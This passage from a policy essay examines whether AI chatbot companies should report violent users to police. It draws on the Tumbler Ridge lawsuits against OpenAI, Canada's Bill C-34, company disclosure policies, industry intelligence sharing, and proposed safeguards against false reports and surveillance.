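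The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended going to the police and that the company's leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They say Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved.

On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that it had no duty to alert the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). One victim's husband had relied on the duty that California places on psychotherapists. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use of the account fell from about 30 messages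 a day to about three in the months before the attack. These points help its case that nobody could have foreseen this particular shooting, but they also suggest that a reporting rule limited to named targets would miss people like Van Rootselaar.

The public may soon be able to judge the warning signs for itself. On 3 December Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, including of tactical advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The court is due to unseal the logs on 8 December. On 17 December Corley will hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

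Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also denies any duty to warn in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If a court finds such a duty in either case, providers will have a strong reason to report more borderline users. If the duty depends on what a company's staff knew, providers will also have a reason to limit what staff read.

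Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. The bill would require AI companies to have crisis protocols for users who express a desire to commit violence, but it sets no national threshold for telling the police. British Columbia had asked for one. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, replied that a duty to inform the authorities was "a different step", and that OpenAI already had a reporting protocol but had made an "egregious human error", according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids 'promising'* (2026). A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill then has to pass both houses.

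A reporting duty would be a major change for Canada. Its previous online harms bill, which lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, except for child abuse material. Geist (2026) points out in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that chatbot conversations are closer to private messages than to public posts.

### When companies say they will call the police

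In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer a case if reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were angry to learn it was scanning their chats. Since April 2026, OpenAI has said that it does notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria are more flexible than they were before the shooting, but they still require the risk to be imminent. OpenAI has also promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, which should save time once it decides to refer someone.

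Anthropic says it may share user information in limited emergencies to prevent death or serious physical injury, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy is broader. Since 8 July 2026, it has allowed disclosure if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, address illegal activity, comply with the law or enforce its terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the change only as added clarity about sharing data. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a good-faith belief has replaced the need for a warrant.

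That overstates the change, because a privacy policy can't remove a legal requirement for police to get a warrant. But the policy does cover property damage and ordinary crime, which the emergency exception in federal law does not. If the Stored Communications Act applies, Anthropic would need another exception in such cases, perhaps by arguing that users consented when they accepted the policy. If the Act doesn't apply, the policy may be the main limit on what Anthropic discloses voluntarily.

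Google and Meta have long had policies across all their services that allow staff to disclose data to prevent death or serious physical harm. These policies don't specify when staff will do so.

### Warning other companies

If a provider bans a plotter without telling its competitors, the plotter may simply move to one of them. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help members learn about new ways of getting past safeguards, but it does not amount to a shared list of banned people.

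Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, proposes a channel for sharing intelligence on terrorists' use of AI. Analysts would check reports from AI companies, online platforms and governments, then share the results with everyone who could use them. The channel could sit within the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that already runs a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Because these fingerprints help platforms recognise copies of known material, while a plotter's questions to an AI are new text each time, Heath also wants members to share patterns of misuse and the methods people use to get around safeguards.

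Governments could give AI companies information they lack about suspicious users. A provider sees suspicious questions without knowing who is asking, and an intelligence agency may know a suspect's email address but not what the suspect has asked a chatbot. War on the Rocks mentions two Washington think tanks that favour sharing more intelligence with AI companies. However, an agency could use tips to steer a company's searches, which would weaken the claim that they are private rather than government searches.

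Antitrust and privacy law both give companies reason to be cautious about sharing records with each other. If competitors agree to turn away the same customer, a court may consider it an illegal boycott. A 2015 law protects American companies that exchange technical signs of hacking, but it doesn't obviously cover the name of someone who asked about biological viruses. Congress let that law lapse in October 2025, then renewed it for short periods. Where the privacy rules of the Stored Communications Act apply, a company may give another company a customer's account details but generally not the messages, so the recipient would learn that someone was banned without seeing the evidence.

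Sharing would also spread the harm from mistakes. If five companies each wrongly ban 200 people a year and all of them honour each other's bans, 1,000 innocent people lose access to five services instead of one. Treating another company's ban as a reason to review an account, rather than close it, would be safer. The Patriot Act of 2001 already gives banks a legal basis for something like this by protecting them from lawsuits when they share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing under its rules.

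### What could go wrong, and what the safeguards would fix

A false report can do lasting damage even when the police quickly see the mistake. In 2021 Google flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his son's infection for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, The New York Times reported. The case of the Florida woman who allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office raises a different problem, because the offence requires that she made the threat in a way that another person could view, according to Business Today. She said that she had used Claude as a diary. If her messages meet that requirement, it may be because Anthropic's staff could read them.

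People who know that their chats may be passed to the police may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. The sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that companies such as OpenAI already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and that forcing them to share it with the police would amplify existing concerns about surveillance. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, adds that a duty to report would presumably extend to email and cloud documents.

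Repressive governments could use the same records to find critics. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao emailed a foreign website a summary of government censorship orders. Yahoo gave the authorities information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. A chatbot's log could reveal far more about a dissident than an email account's registration details.

De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards. Software would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. Companies could not send unflagged conversations in bulk, and would delete collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could not use the data for other crimes. Independent boards would review the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

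The narrow purpose is the most valuable of these because it would keep most people's conversations out of the system. It would also be the hardest to preserve, because a law limited to catastrophic misuse would not have covered Van Rootselaar, and a legislature responding to a school shooting would probably want the law to cover such attacks.

Requiring a warrant protects users when the government demands their conversations, but not when a company volunteers them, so a law would have to limit voluntary reports too. Deleting records by a set date limits what a government or thief can obtain, but it also erases evidence of the early stages of slow plots. Letting a judge extend the period for a particular account would preserve some of that evidence, but only for plotters who have already attracted suspicion.

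If users could sue over being reported, a provider could face one claim for reporting a user and another, as in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for staying silent. Congress protects banks from lawsuits over their suspicious activity reports. Giving AI companies the same protection would resolve the conflict in favour of reporting, and they would report more people, including more innocent ones.

An oversight board could check whether that was happening by reading samples of the cases a company referred and the cases it dismissed, without publishing either. Geist wants companies to be far more open about their reporting rules. Companies could also publish how many users they refer and how many of those turn out to be harmless. These totals wouldn't show plotters what to avoid typing, as detailed rules might.
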